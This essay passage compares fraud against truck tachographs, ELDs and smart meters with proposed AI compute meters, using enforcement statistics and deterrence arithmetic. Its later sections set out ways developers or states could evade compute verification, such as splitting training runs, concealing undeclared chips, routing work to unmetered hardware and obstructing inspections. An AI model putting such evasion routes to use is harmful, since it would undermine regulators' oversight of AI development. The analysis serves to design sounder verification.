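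Roadside inspectors are poorly placed to catch this too. Since 1 April 2026, they have been able to order a driver off the road for false logs caused by ELD tampering, according to Overdrive's *ELD tampering in crosshairs for CVSA’s annual Roadcheck blitz* (2026). The following month, tampering was the driver focus of Roadcheck, an annual three-day inspection campaign. Inspectors issued 146 of these orders for tampering, Heavy Duty Trucking (2026) reports. FleetOwner's *CVSA releases 2026 Roadcheck results highlighting vehicle and driver violations* (2026) counts 53,271 driver inspections, so about 0.3% led to an order for tampering. That share may understate how common tampering is, because the organisers had announced the dates and the focus in February, and a false log uploaded during an inspection is meant to get past this kind of check.

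### The regulator's new vetting

In December 2025, FMCSA announced what it called a complete overhaul. Its staff would check each vendor's contact details and the device's technical specifications and pictures, then compare the application with the lists of active, inactive and revoked products. These checks should make it harder for a vendor to re-register a revoked device under a new name, but they are unlikely to reveal a function the vendor left out of the documents.

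Manufacturers still self-certify, according to the consultancy Trucksafe, so Transport Topics seems premature in describing the overhaul as a replacement for self-certification. In February 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Securing Our Roads* still listed stronger vetting under "What's next". In November, Land Line reported that the agency had not yet said whether it would abolish self-certification, though it expected to propose new rules soon.

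The American Trucking Associations, which represents hauliers, wants independent bodies to certify the devices and recheck them regularly as the technology changes. According to FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*, the association also wants software to check for impossible distances and missing file numbers, and vendors to have a verified presence in the United States. The last proposal addresses a problem that laboratory testing can't, since a certificate doesn't help much if investigators can't reach the company behind the device.

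As a cheaper first step, FMCSA could buy registered devices anonymously and call their support lines. Greek researchers used a similar method to expose short deliveries at fuel pumps.

Hauliers bear much of the burden when self-certification fails. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) says they must replace the revoked devices by 12 January 2027 or have their drivers taken off the road. Until then, their drivers are supposed to use paper logs or logging software. The instructions were also confusing. Garner-Bunch notes that the department told inspectors in its announcement to start enforcing the ban on 24 November, but did not explain how this fitted with the 60 days it had given hauliers.

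### German smart meters that had to wait

Strict certification can also delay deployment. Germany's smart meters send their readings through a gateway, a communications box that protects the data, and a 2016 law required BSI to certify the gateways. Compulsory installation was due to start in 2017, with large consumers, but it couldn't begin until three independent manufacturers had suitable products. BSI issued the first certificate in December 2018 and the third a year later, so the duty to install took effect in early 2020, about three years late.

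The smart meter gateways had security certificates, but in March 2021 a court in Münster provisionally suspended the duty to install them because they didn't meet all the legal requirements for working with other equipment.

Security testing caused only part of the delay. The manufacturers also had to develop a new product to detailed technical rules, and waiting for three of them was a deliberate choice to protect buyers from depending on one supplier. A regulator that wants both strong certification and competition should expect to wait until the last manufacturer it needs is certified.

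### Why the two truck regimes are hard to compare

Independent certification makes an attack harder, because the fraudster has to beat a device that professionals have already tried to break. It also makes a known authority answerable for each approved version. Self-certification lets a vendor start selling quickly and fix a bug without waiting for a laboratory. It also means small vendors can afford to enter the market, which should keep prices down for small hauliers. But drivers, inspectors and rival firms then discover the faults after the devices are in use.

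The case for independent testing is much stronger when a recorder's buyers may want false records. Customers normally stop buying from a vendor whose product is bad, but a haulier who wants to break the rules may choose an ELD because the vendor's support staff will rewrite the log.

Comparing two European updates with 121 American revocations does not show that certification works, because the two counts measure different things. A European update repairs a flaw that someone might exploit, while an American revocation may follow fraud by the vendor or a failure to meet a technical requirement. One update can also affect a large part of the fleet. In 1998, Anderson put VDO's share of the European tachograph market at about 75%, and Applus+ Laboratories more recently described one company's dominance of motion sensors as a monopoly. The American market has far more models, so the same number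 of affected trucks would lead to more revocations.

Tachographs and ELDs are also open to different kinds of fraud, because a tachograph relies on a sealed sensor and an approved workshop, while an ELD relies on the engine's data and often on the vendor's servers. Both counts also depend on how hard the authorities looked. The jump in American revocations in November 2026 followed an investigation that took hundreds of hours.

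Canada would be a better comparison, because it requires independent certification for the same kind of device that American vendors certify themselves. Researchers could buy a random sample of models from each country's list and have one laboratory attack them all without knowing which list each came from. They would also have to test whether vendors' support lines will change records on request, since a secure device does little to prevent this.

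## How common recorder fraud is and what deters it

European officers stop well over a million trucks and buses a year, but the results can't show how many tachographs are false. What officers find depends on which vehicles they stop and how closely they look. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- Prevalence: the share of all recorders that someone has manipulated.
- Detection rate: the share of checks in which an inspector finds an offence.
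- Offences per check: the number of offences divided by the number of checks. One truck can contribute several.
- Convictions: the cases in which a court accepts the evidence.

In 2025, Belgian inspectors checked 20,456 trucks and buses for breaches of the driving and rest-time rules, according to The Brussels Times' *Sharp increase in driving offences over 2025*. They found offences in 1,618 of them, or 7.9%. Those vehicles had 6,760 offences in total, an average of 4.2 each, so the number of offences per 100 checks (33) was about four times the percentage of vehicles with an offence.

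The Belgian inspectors made almost a third fewer checks than in 2015 but found 75% more offences, so offences per check rose to about two and a half times the 2015 level. Drivers may have broken the rules more often, but inspectors may also have got better at choosing which vehicles to stop or examined each one more thoroughly.

Convictions are the furthest from prevalence, because devices that officers can rarely find, such as Britain's radio-controlled ones, seldom reach a court.

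### How choosing suspects changes the result

Suppose 1,000 trucks pass a checkpoint and 50 of them, or 5%, have a manipulated tachograph (all the figures in this example are invented). The officers have time to inspect 100. If they choose at random, they will stop about five manipulated trucks. If they pick trucks that look suspicious, they might stop 20, and 20% of their checks could be positive. In general:

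detection rate = prevalence × (chance of stopping a manipulated truck / chance of stopping any truck) × chance that a check finds the device

Here 5% of all trucks were manipulated, and the officers stopped 40% of those but only 10% of all trucks. Manipulated trucks were therefore four times as common among the stopped trucks as on the road, so the detection rate is 20% if every check finds the device. If checks find only one device in ten, the rate falls to 2%. The detection rate can therefore be four times the true rate of manipulation or less than half of it, depending on how many devices the checks find.

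Anderson's 1998 figure of 20–40% of vehicles with signs of interference has this problem, because it covered only hauliers linked to persistent offenders.

EU countries must also give each haulier a risk rating, based on the number and severity of its past offences, and use it to target checks. This targeting is sensible, but it can reinforce itself, because inspectors visit badly rated firms more often and so find more offences there, while a firm that nobody has checked keeps a clean record.

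### What EU inspectors found in 2021 and 2022

EU law requires each country to check the records of at least 3% of the days that drivers work. According to the European Commission's *Implementation in 2021-2022 of Regulation (EC) No 561/2006* (2024), national authorities checked 111.7 million working days in those two years, and the EU average was 4.7%. Six countries fell short: Malta (0.5%), Ireland (0.7%), Hungary (1.5%), Cyprus and Slovenia (2.4% each) and Lithuania (2.7%).

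The 4.7% matches a simple average of the 27 national percentages, in which Malta counts as much as Germany. Without Romania, at 21.3%, the average would be 4.1%.

An inspector checks a day by reading its record, which can be done weeks later. At the roadside, officers stopped 3.56 million vehicles and read 72.4 million days of records, or about 19 days per driver. Checks at hauliers' premises covered another 39.3 million days.

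The chance that an officer stops a truck on any particular day is much lower than 4.7%. The countries' combined minimum was 61.5 million days. If that was 3% of the total, drivers worked roughly two billion days, and officers stopped a vehicle on fewer than one in 500 of them. Only someone examining the truck can find a device that leaves no contradiction in the record, so it will not be found on all the other days.

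The European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024) gives the offences by type and country. One category covers tachographs that don't work properly, and another covers "misuse or manipulation". Roadside officers recorded 87,233 offences in the second category:

| | Vehicles checked at the roadside | Misuse or manipulation offences | Offences per 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal | 45,106 | 5,981 | 13.3 |
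| Netherlands | 26,874 | 1,740 | 6.5 |
| Poland | 317,251 | 18,191 | 5.7 |
| Germany | 713,119 | 19,610 | 2.7 |
| Italy | 525,438 | 919 | 0.2 |
| Spain | 467,199 | 408 | 0.1 |
| EU | 3,564,138 | 87,233 | 2.4 |

The 150-fold difference between Portugal and Spain probably arises mostly because the two countries look for different things or count them differently, though Portuguese drivers may also cheat more. The category is also too broad to measure tampering, because a driver can misuse an intact tachograph, such as by borrowing a colleague's card.

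Inspectors at hauliers' premises recorded 175,494 offences of misuse or manipulation, of which the Netherlands reported 156,173. The Dutch total works out to 3.6 offences for every driver whose records inspectors checked, compared with about one for every 28 drivers in the rest of the EU. Dutch roadside figures are much less unusual, so Dutch inspectors at premises were probably counting each incorrect entry as a separate offence.

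Some of the other extremes come from gaps in the data:

- Malta's share of misuse and manipulation, 39% of its roadside offences, represents nine offences. Its one officer checked 22 vehicles in two years.
- Latvia has the EU's lowest overall rate, 0.08 offences per 100 days checked. It reported no offences from premises, but the days checked there still count in the calculation.
- Slovenia's roadside rate jumped from 2.69 to 44.67 per 100 days. It listed no working days for foreign vehicles, which made up almost two-thirds of those it stopped.

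The European Commission concludes that targeted checks at premises are more efficient than random roadside checks, because premises checks found 3.81 offences per 100 days and roadside checks found 2.11. But Dutch and Polish inspectors recorded 61% of the offences found at premises. Without those two countries, premises checks found fewer offences per 100 days (1.7) than roadside checks (2.0). Neither comparison accounts for how many hours the inspectors worked, which is needed to judge efficiency.

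### What the next reports will count

The report for 2023–2024 does not appear to be out yet, although countries had to submit their data by 30 September 2025. Many countries submitted their 2021–2022 data late, the last of them eight months after the deadline.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/907* (2026) sets out a new form that countries will use from the 2027–2028 period. They will have to report checks that found no infringement, the number of checks triggered by a haulier's risk rating, and the number of vehicles with the wrong version of the tachograph. The data for that period are due in September 2029.

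Counting clean checks is the most useful change to the form, because it makes the detection rate easy to calculate. If a country made 10,000 roadside checks and 8,500 were clean, inspectors found at least one offence in 15% of them. But the form doesn't record how many targeted checks were clean, so it won't show whether targeting works. It also still combines misuse and manipulation in one row.

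Measuring how common tachograph fraud is requires a random sample, like the one behind the American estimate of odometer fraud. Suppose inspectors chose 1,000 trucks at random, had a workshop examine each one thoroughly, and found that 5% had a manipulated tachograph. The margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. The true share would be somewhat higher, because even a good workshop misses some manipulation, but this would be a far better estimate than 3.56 million ordinary checks can provide. Tachograph fraud can't be estimated remotely, unlike tampering with fishing vessels' tracking. Researchers could estimate how often crews disable that tracking because satellites cover most of the fleet.

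### Reading tachographs from the roadside

Officers can read some data from newer tachographs by radio before they decide which trucks to stop. EU countries had to equip their authorities with remote readers by August 2024. A check then has up to four steps:

1. The reader requests data from the tachograph of a passing truck.
2. The tachograph sends a short summary, including warnings such as a motion conflict, a sensor fault or an interruption of the power supply.
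3. If the summary looks suspicious, officers stop the truck and download the full record.
4. If they still suspect tampering, specialists examine the sensor, its seal and the wiring, usually in a workshop.

The radio data can justify stopping a vehicle, but the EU's 2014 tachograph regulation rules out automatic penalties based on it. This limit is sensible because the warnings can have innocent causes, such as a ferry crossing or a failing battery.

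Suppose the reader flags 30 of the 50 manipulated trucks in the earlier example, along with 48 of the 950 honest ones. Officers who stopped only flagged trucks would find manipulation in up to 38% of their checks, even though only 5% of all the trucks are manipulated. As readers become more common, the share of checks that find manipulation could rise while fraud falls. A country that wants to track the trend in fraud should therefore keep some stops random.

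The reader cannot check trucks that have no radio link. In 2021–2022, only about 2% of the vehicles checked had a smart tachograph. Since then, only operators on international routes have had to replace older models, so a dishonest domestic haulier can keep an older one to avoid the reader. The reader could also miss an emulator that only lowers the recorded speed, since this may not trigger a motion conflict.

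The fourth step depends on people who know how to find manipulation. Euro Control Route, a network of national inspectorates, runs masterclasses in Germany on manipulation, but few people attend. The Netherlands reported sending two people over the two years.

### The penalty that would make cheating unprofitable

The reasoning about a technician offered a bribe also applies to operators. One who thinks only about money will not cheat if:

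chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose a driver gains €100 from a day of false records. If inspectors check 4.7% of days and a check finds the device one time in ten, the chance of detection is 0.047 × 0.1 = 0.47%, or about one in 213. The penalty then has to exceed:

€100 / 0.0047 ≈ €21,300

The gain and the one-in-ten chance are invented. The calculation also assumes that inspectors are no more likely to check a cheat than anyone else, that the operator knows the odds, and that the operator treats a small risk of a large fine as equal to its average cost. It leaves out the price of the device and the many hauliers who would not cheat however much they stood to gain.

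The most important assumption is that each false day brings its own penalty. Across roadside and premises checks, inspectors read about 26 days of records per driver. A driver who cheats every day gains €2,600 over that time. If one check leads to a single fine, and still has only a one-in-ten chance of finding the device, the fine has to exceed €2,600 / 0.0047, or about €550,000.

That is probably too high, because an inspector is more likely to notice 26 false days than one. If each false day had an independent 10% chance of being discovered, the inspector would find the fraud 94% of the time, and a fine of about €59,000 would be enough. But the chances aren't fully independent, since a device that fools an inspector on Monday's record will usually fool him on Tuesday's too.

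### Fines, licences and prison

The European Commission describes the fines in a few countries. The last column shows how likely detection would have to be for the highest fine to cancel out a €100 gain:

| | Highest fine | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | €400, for failing to use a tachograph or damaging one | 25% |
| Denmark, driver | DKK 6,000 (about €800) | 12% |
| Denmark, haulier | DKK 12,000 (about €1,600) | 6% |
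| Netherlands | €10,375 | 1% |

None of these fines would be enough to deter fraud at a 0.47% chance of detection. The Danish and Dutch amounts are the maximums on general penalty scales, so a driver caught with a device could pay less, or face other charges.

Besides being fined, a haulier that commits a serious infringement can lose its good repute, which it needs to keep its operating licence. Losing the licence would end the business, so this risk may worry a large haulier more than any fine in the table. An employed driver has less to lose in this way.

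In the best-documented cases, such as those in Britain and Belgium, the people sentenced to prison were suppliers. This makes sense because one supplier can equip many trucks. In Sweden, tampering itself can now lead to prison too.

Lithuania raised its penalties for breaking driving-time rules and misusing tachographs two- to fivefold in 2022. It now treats driving on someone else's card as seriously as manipulating the tachograph. This closes a loophole, since a borrowed card can hide as many hours as an emulator.

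Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice in 2021 weakened deterrence. In March, the court held that a driver who can't produce his record sheets for several of the 28 days before a check commits a single infringement and may receive only one penalty. A driver who withholds one incriminating sheet can therefore withhold another 20 without increasing the penalty.

In September, the court held that a country could not punish a tachograph infringement committed in another member state. The Netherlands complained that this hampered enforcement, since Dutch officers who stopped a truck and found false records from Germany could do nothing about them. More than a third of the vehicles that officers stop in the EU are foreign, so the gap was large. The European Parliament's *Minimum requirements on minimum breaks and daily and weekly rest periods* explains that a 2024 regulation closed it by allowing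 countries to penalise infringements committed elsewhere, provided nobody has already done so.

### Whether certainty or severity deters more

In the formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but in practice penalties have a ceiling. A fine can't take more than a haulier owns, so once a fine is large enough to bankrupt a small firm, raising it to €550,000 would add no deterrence. Courts are also likely to demand stronger proof before imposing a ruinous penalty, which lowers the chance of a conviction.

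Truck statistics are little help in comparing the two. Bulgarian authorities told the European Commission that higher fines had reduced traffic offences, but the country's rate rose from 0.1 to 0.2 offences per 100 days checked. Lithuania's rate rose from 0.9 to 2.6 in the period when it raised its penalties. Inspectors may have found more of the offences drivers were already committing, so neither increase shows that higher fines failed.

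Comparing countries by how much they check is no more informative. Romania checked the largest share of working days and found only 0.18 offences per 100, while Austria, which also checked far more than the minimum (7.7% of days), found 6.26. Countries count offences so differently that a real deterrent effect of checking could easily fail to show up in these figures.

Odometer fraud in Belgium fell mostly before the courts began imposing stiff penalties, which suggests that the certainty of being caught mattered more than the severity of the punishment. But in Gujarat, the factories that cut their pollution after the audit reforms were mostly those facing the harshest penalties, so reliable detection seems to have worked best when the penalties were severe.

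For tachographs, detection looks like the better place to spend money, because it is so unlikely at present. Suppose targeting made inspectors four times as likely to check a manipulated day, and better training let them find the device half the time. The penalty needed to cancel out a €100 gain would fall from €21,300 to:

€100 / (4 × 0.047 × 0.5) ≈ €1,060

Denmark's highest fine for hauliers already exceeds that, although a single fine for many false days would still be too low.

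Reported enforcement capacity, by contrast, has fallen. Between 2019–2020 and 2021–2022, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the equipment available to them fell from about 13,000 units to 8,336. Part of the fall in equipment may be a reporting error, since Romania listed no equipment but checked more working days than any other country.

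## Whether mandated compute meters would fare better

A compute meter would count the operations, or single steps of arithmetic, that an AI chip performs, much as an electricity meter records kilowatt-hours. Governments care about the total because developers generally use more computation to train more capable models. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties, such as risk assessments and incident reports, on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. An American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ until it was revoked in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the rules rely on figures developers report themselves.

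The total for a training run is roughly:

operations = chips × operations per second × seconds

A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second (an assumed figure) performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. A developer would need around 3,200 such chips running for that long to reach the EU threshold, and ten times as many to reach the American one.

### Three designs and how far along they are

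| Design | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted counters | Report totals that the chip already keeps | Designers built the counters for debugging, not for use against a dishonest owner |
| Usage allowance | Count down as the chip works and stop it at zero | Each counting circuit is small and exposed |
| Guarantee processor in a secure enclosure | Watch the chip's data and sign statements about its work | Everything depends on one processor and one enclosure |

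The cheapest option is to adapt existing counters. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already tracks operations, memory accesses and power use. Ansari thinks a regulator could use these counters if cloud companies cooperate, but considers them the weakest of the three options against cheating.

A usage allowance would work like South Africa's prepaid electricity meters, with a signed licence in place of the 20-digit token. One proposal spreads 10,000 small circuits across the chip, each with its own allowance. Each circuit would need under 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.

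Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose the most ambitious design, known as FlexHEG. It puts the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second "guarantee processor", which handles all the data going in and out. This processor could certify that a developer trained a model with fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the exact number. If somebody broke into the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key that signs these statements, and could also destroy the chip.

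Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years, then add it to existing chips. Two years later, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) wrote in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's counters did not yet exist.

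### What the law required by late 2026

Neither American nor EU law required a compute meter by late 2026. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require tracking where chips are, not how much they compute. The 2025 text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. In one method of location verification, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby.

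The bill, which would also require the department to study further safeguards, passed a House committee in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). At the start of December, lawmakers were still trying to attach parts of it to the annual defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Under a Commerce Department rule from November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The threshold applies to the chips' capacity, regardless of how much they are used, and officials enforce it through licences and customer records.

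The nearest thing to adapted counters is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a commercial software product that runs on the operator's own machines. Nvidia describes it as an opt-in service that customers install to monitor how much they use their chips. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would make some overseas cloud providers use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement covers more than 100,000 chips, but it comes from a supplier, and its announced purpose is to stop smuggling.

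### The argument from older recorders

The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. Operators would gain from under-reporting their computation.
2. They hold the hardware.
3. Operators have defeated other recorders in that position, often without breaking the cryptography.
4. Compute meters would have inputs, intermediaries and gaps too.
5. A meter alone will therefore not give reliable records.

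The first premise assumes an incentive that not everyone has. A developer far below the threshold has nothing to hide, and a cloud company that bills by the hour wants every hour recorded. Its customer would complain about an inflated total, as a taxi passenger might. But a developer that runs its own chips sends no bill, so neither check applies. Developers just above a threshold have the most to gain from a small error. Under a treaty between rival states, the premise is hard to dispute, because secret extra training is what the treaty would prohibit.

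Many developers rent their hardware from cloud companies. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) accept that these companies could check their customers' use under domestic law, but doubt that rival states would find anyone they all trusted to do the same under a treaty. Cloud companies also have a reason to be lenient, since they want to keep their customers, as New York's emissions-testing stations did.

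The third premise rests on a biased sample, because recorders that work rarely make the news. Nobody knows what share of tachographs give false records, let alone what share of compute meters would. The known examples therefore support the claim that some operators would defeat a compute meter, but not that most would. They also show that the strength of the cryptography can be irrelevant, since a better cipher would not have stopped the tachograph emulator or South Africa's ghost vendors.

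An engineer could object to the fourth premise that counting inside the chip removes the parts drivers have attacked, since there would be no cable to splice and no gearbox sensor to hold a magnet against. This is an advantage over the tachograph, but it protects only the count for each chip. The rules concern the total computation used for a model, which may come from thousands of chips. Somebody has to declare which chips worked on the model and add up their counts without including the same work twice, and a false declaration would make the total wrong even if every chip counted correctly.

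Splitting a training run takes advantage of this. Ansari cites a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. In theory, its developers could have presented the work as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations. Each meter would still have recorded accurately, as the tachographs did when drivers swapped trucks halfway.

Even the unit of measurement is open to dispute. A chip can calculate with short, less precise numbers or long, more precise ones, and an operation on short numbers takes less work. A simple counter would count both kinds of operation equally, as Watt's counter did with short and full strokes.

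Compute meters would also still need intermediaries. Technicians might have to fit the guarantee processor, and someone would have to issue licences for a usage allowance. Eskom's breach shows how insiders could abuse the power to issue those licences.

Few proponents of compute meters would object to this conclusion, because they don't propose relying on a meter alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The argument still applies to a government that mandates the meter without the other checks. Governments would be tempted to do this because a meter is easier to specify than a staff of inspectors.

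One of the supporting checks is compute accounting, a form of reconciliation similar to the energy balance on a power line:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − verified chip-hours

A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 6.5 million of them, the remaining 700,000 could be idle time or repairs, but they would also be enough for about 970 chips to work on something secret all month.

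Verification is the difficult part. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a sample of the declared work, but this requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Power readings are less intrusive, but Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation.

### Why AI chips may be easier to police than trucks

| | Tachographs | Compute meters |
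|---|---|---|
| Operators | Many hauliers, some with one truck | A handful at the frontier |
| Location | On the road | In large data centres |
| Devices a worthwhile fraud needs | One | Hundreds or thousands |
| Cost of a better seal | High relative to the device | Low relative to the chip |
| Most capable attacker | A specialist supplier | A state |

The most important difference may be the small number of operators. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), only a handful of organisations develop the most capable models, typically with more than 100,000 H100s or similar chips. Regulators could know every one of these organisations, whereas roadside officers checking tachographs must choose which of many unfamiliar trucks to stop.

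Expensive chips also make good protection affordable. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra cost of 1–2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, and up to 20% with strong political support. For a hypothetical $30,000 chip, that would be $300–600, or as much as $6,000, far more than the budget for a lead seal on a gearbox.

The scale of the fraud would also help inspectors. A driver can falsify his whole record by altering one tachograph, but a developer would have to alter many meters to make much difference. A developer that used 4,000 of the chips in the earlier example for 90 days would perform about 1.24 × 10²⁵ operations. To report less than 10²⁵, it would have to hide the work of at least 785 chips, nearly a fifth of the total.

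Altering hundreds of chips by hand takes people, and any of them may talk. If 50 employees knew about the fraud and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a year (both figures are invented), the formula for complaints against São Paulo's shops gives the chance of at least one report:

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Independence is doubtful here, because an employer can choose loyal people for the job and a government can threaten them. Baker and colleagues accept that whistleblower programmes depend on the number of accomplices and their loyalty.

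The argument from scale also depends on people having to alter the chips one at a time. If a software flaw let an operator change every meter at once, a small team could commit the fraud.

Frequent inspection is feasible because the chips stay in a few buildings. An inspector could visit a large data centre every month, whereas officers rarely stop any particular truck. But the visits would need funding, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the American agency that enforces chip export rules as extremely short of resources.

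### How many chips inspectors would have to examine

Suppose a share *f* of the chips at a site have altered meters, and an inspection recognises an altered one with probability *d*. The chance that one randomly chosen chip exposes the fraud is *f* × *d*, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *f* × *d*. If inspectors examine *n* chips, the chance of finding at least one altered meter is:

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

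For 95% confidence, *n* has to be at least:

log(0.05) / log(1 − *f* × *d*)

| Share of chips altered | Inspections needed if *d* = 1 | Inspections needed if *d* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,978 |

The number of inspections needed hardly depends on the size of the site, as long as inspectors examine a small part of it. If 10% of the meters are false, 29 inspections that never miss a false meter give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 100,000. The developer with 4,000 chips would be easier to catch, because it has to alter almost 20% of them. For the same 95% chance, inspectors would need to examine 14 chips if they recognised every altered one, or 75 if they recognised one in five.

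An operator could instead make every meter under-report slightly. A single perfect inspection would then expose the fraud, but a slight under-reading might be much harder to recognise. If inspectors had only a 2% chance of noticing it on each chip, they would again need 149 inspections.

The formula assumes that inspections are independent. They aren't if *d* = 0.2 means a one-in-five chance that the inspectors' test can detect this kind of alteration at all. A test that can't detect the alteration will miss it on every chip, so even thousands of inspections leave the chance of detection at about 20%. Inspectors would then do better to use several different tests than to examine more chips with the same one.

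Another assumption is that inspectors can choose chips at random themselves, and that the operator can't predict the choice or replace the chips before the inspection. Recent experience with chip exports is discouraging. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed after obstruction prevented some shipment inspections, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

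A treaty could treat obstruction as a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume the worst when a country refuses to cooperate. Without such a rule, an operator that had altered a fifth of its meters would always do better to refuse an inspection.

The formula also assumes a complete inventory, since inspectors can't select a chip they don't know about. If an operator lists 90,000 chips with untampered meters and keeps another 10,000 chips in an undeclared building, inspectors could examine all 90,000 meters and find nothing wrong.

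### What tamper evidence would have to achieve

The chance *d* depends largely on whether tampering leaves a trace. Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a meter that only reports past work, as long as nobody could alter many devices undetected. For a system that limits future work, they argue that the enclosure would also have to disable the chip first, because an operator who no longer cares about being caught could otherwise break it open and keep using the chip.

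Petrie and colleagues use stronger language in their overview, calling the enclosure "tamper-proof" and saying it must withstand attacks even by states. They acknowledge, however, that early versions may have to compromise on security. The more modest claim is the one to plan around, because no one has shown that an enclosure can meet the stronger one.

Ansari recommends the same standard as nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to make sure that a country can't divert material without leaving evidence, rather than making diversion physically impossible. For companies, he thinks it is enough that cheating costs more than complying. This resembles the deterrence condition for hauliers, except that the difficulty of the attack provides some of the deterrence that would otherwise have to come from the fine.

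Researchers closest to the hardware are cautious about current technology. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report came out of a workshop with hardware-security specialists, list robust protection against tampering as an open challenge. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until there is substantial progress. Ansari cites a RAND report that found the H100's existing security features don't protect the chip itself from physical attack. Chipmakers designed those features to keep cloud customers' data separate, so this isn't a product defect.

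False alarms need as much attention as missed tampering. Suppose, as an invented rate, that heat, vibration or careless maintenance breaks 0.1% of enclosures each year at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors would find about 100 accidentally broken enclosures a year, and an operator could hide a few deliberate breaks among them. If enclosures destroyed their chips when broken, these accidents would also cost an honest operator $3 million a year at the price used above. As with Britain's ankle tags, somebody should measure the rate of accidental damage before any law penalizes operators for broken enclosures.

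### States, shared flaws and repairs

Unlike a truck driver who buys an emulator, some governments can run a semiconductor laboratory. Ansari thinks a state could defeat the protection on individual chips, but that doing so to thousands would be uneconomic. He is more worried about a state interfering with a chip's design or manufacture, because every copy would then contain the change.

Sampling would do little to expose a factory that altered every chip in the same way, because comparing the chips with one another would show no difference. Inspectors would have to compare a chip with a design they trusted, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. A government that imports chips from a rival country may suspect even an honest manufacturer of adding a secret way to read or disable them, so Petrie and colleagues want the design of the guarantee processor to be public.

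An accidental flaw, like the one that gave South African households free credit when the voltage fell, can be just as widespread. A few companies supply most AI chips, so one flaw in a compute meter could affect most of the computation that a treaty was meant to limit. Using several different meter designs would reduce this risk, but each would need its own security testing.

Software flaws could be fixed sooner in compute meters than in tachographs, whose owners can wait up to two years for a compulsory security update. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could demand an update every three months, for example, and block the chip if it didn't get one. If the deadlines were spread evenly, the average wait would be about six weeks. But whoever approves the updates would have great power over the chips. Requiring several governments to agree would limit that power but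 could delay an urgent repair.

No update can repair a flaw in a chip's circuits. Petrie and Aarne cite an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute, suggesting that older chips remain useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation goes on sale. A dishonest operator could therefore keep using the flawed generation for about three years after a corrected one goes on sale, unless a law forced it to replace the chips early.

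### Moving the work to chips without meters

An operator can under-report its computing without tampering with a meter by doing some of the work on unmetered chips. Suppose a developer uses 3,000 metered chips for 90 days, at the same speed as before. It reports 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU threshold. If it also uses 1,000 older, unregistered chips that are a third as fast, the true total is about 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. Every meter would still be accurate, just as an electricity meter is when a household wires its water heater around it.

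Training one model across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange huge amounts of data. New methods need much less communication. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) over ordinary internet connections between continents. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with those used to train the most advanced models. Scher and Thiergart nevertheless conclude that inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips, which would weaken the advantage of having only a few large sites to visit.

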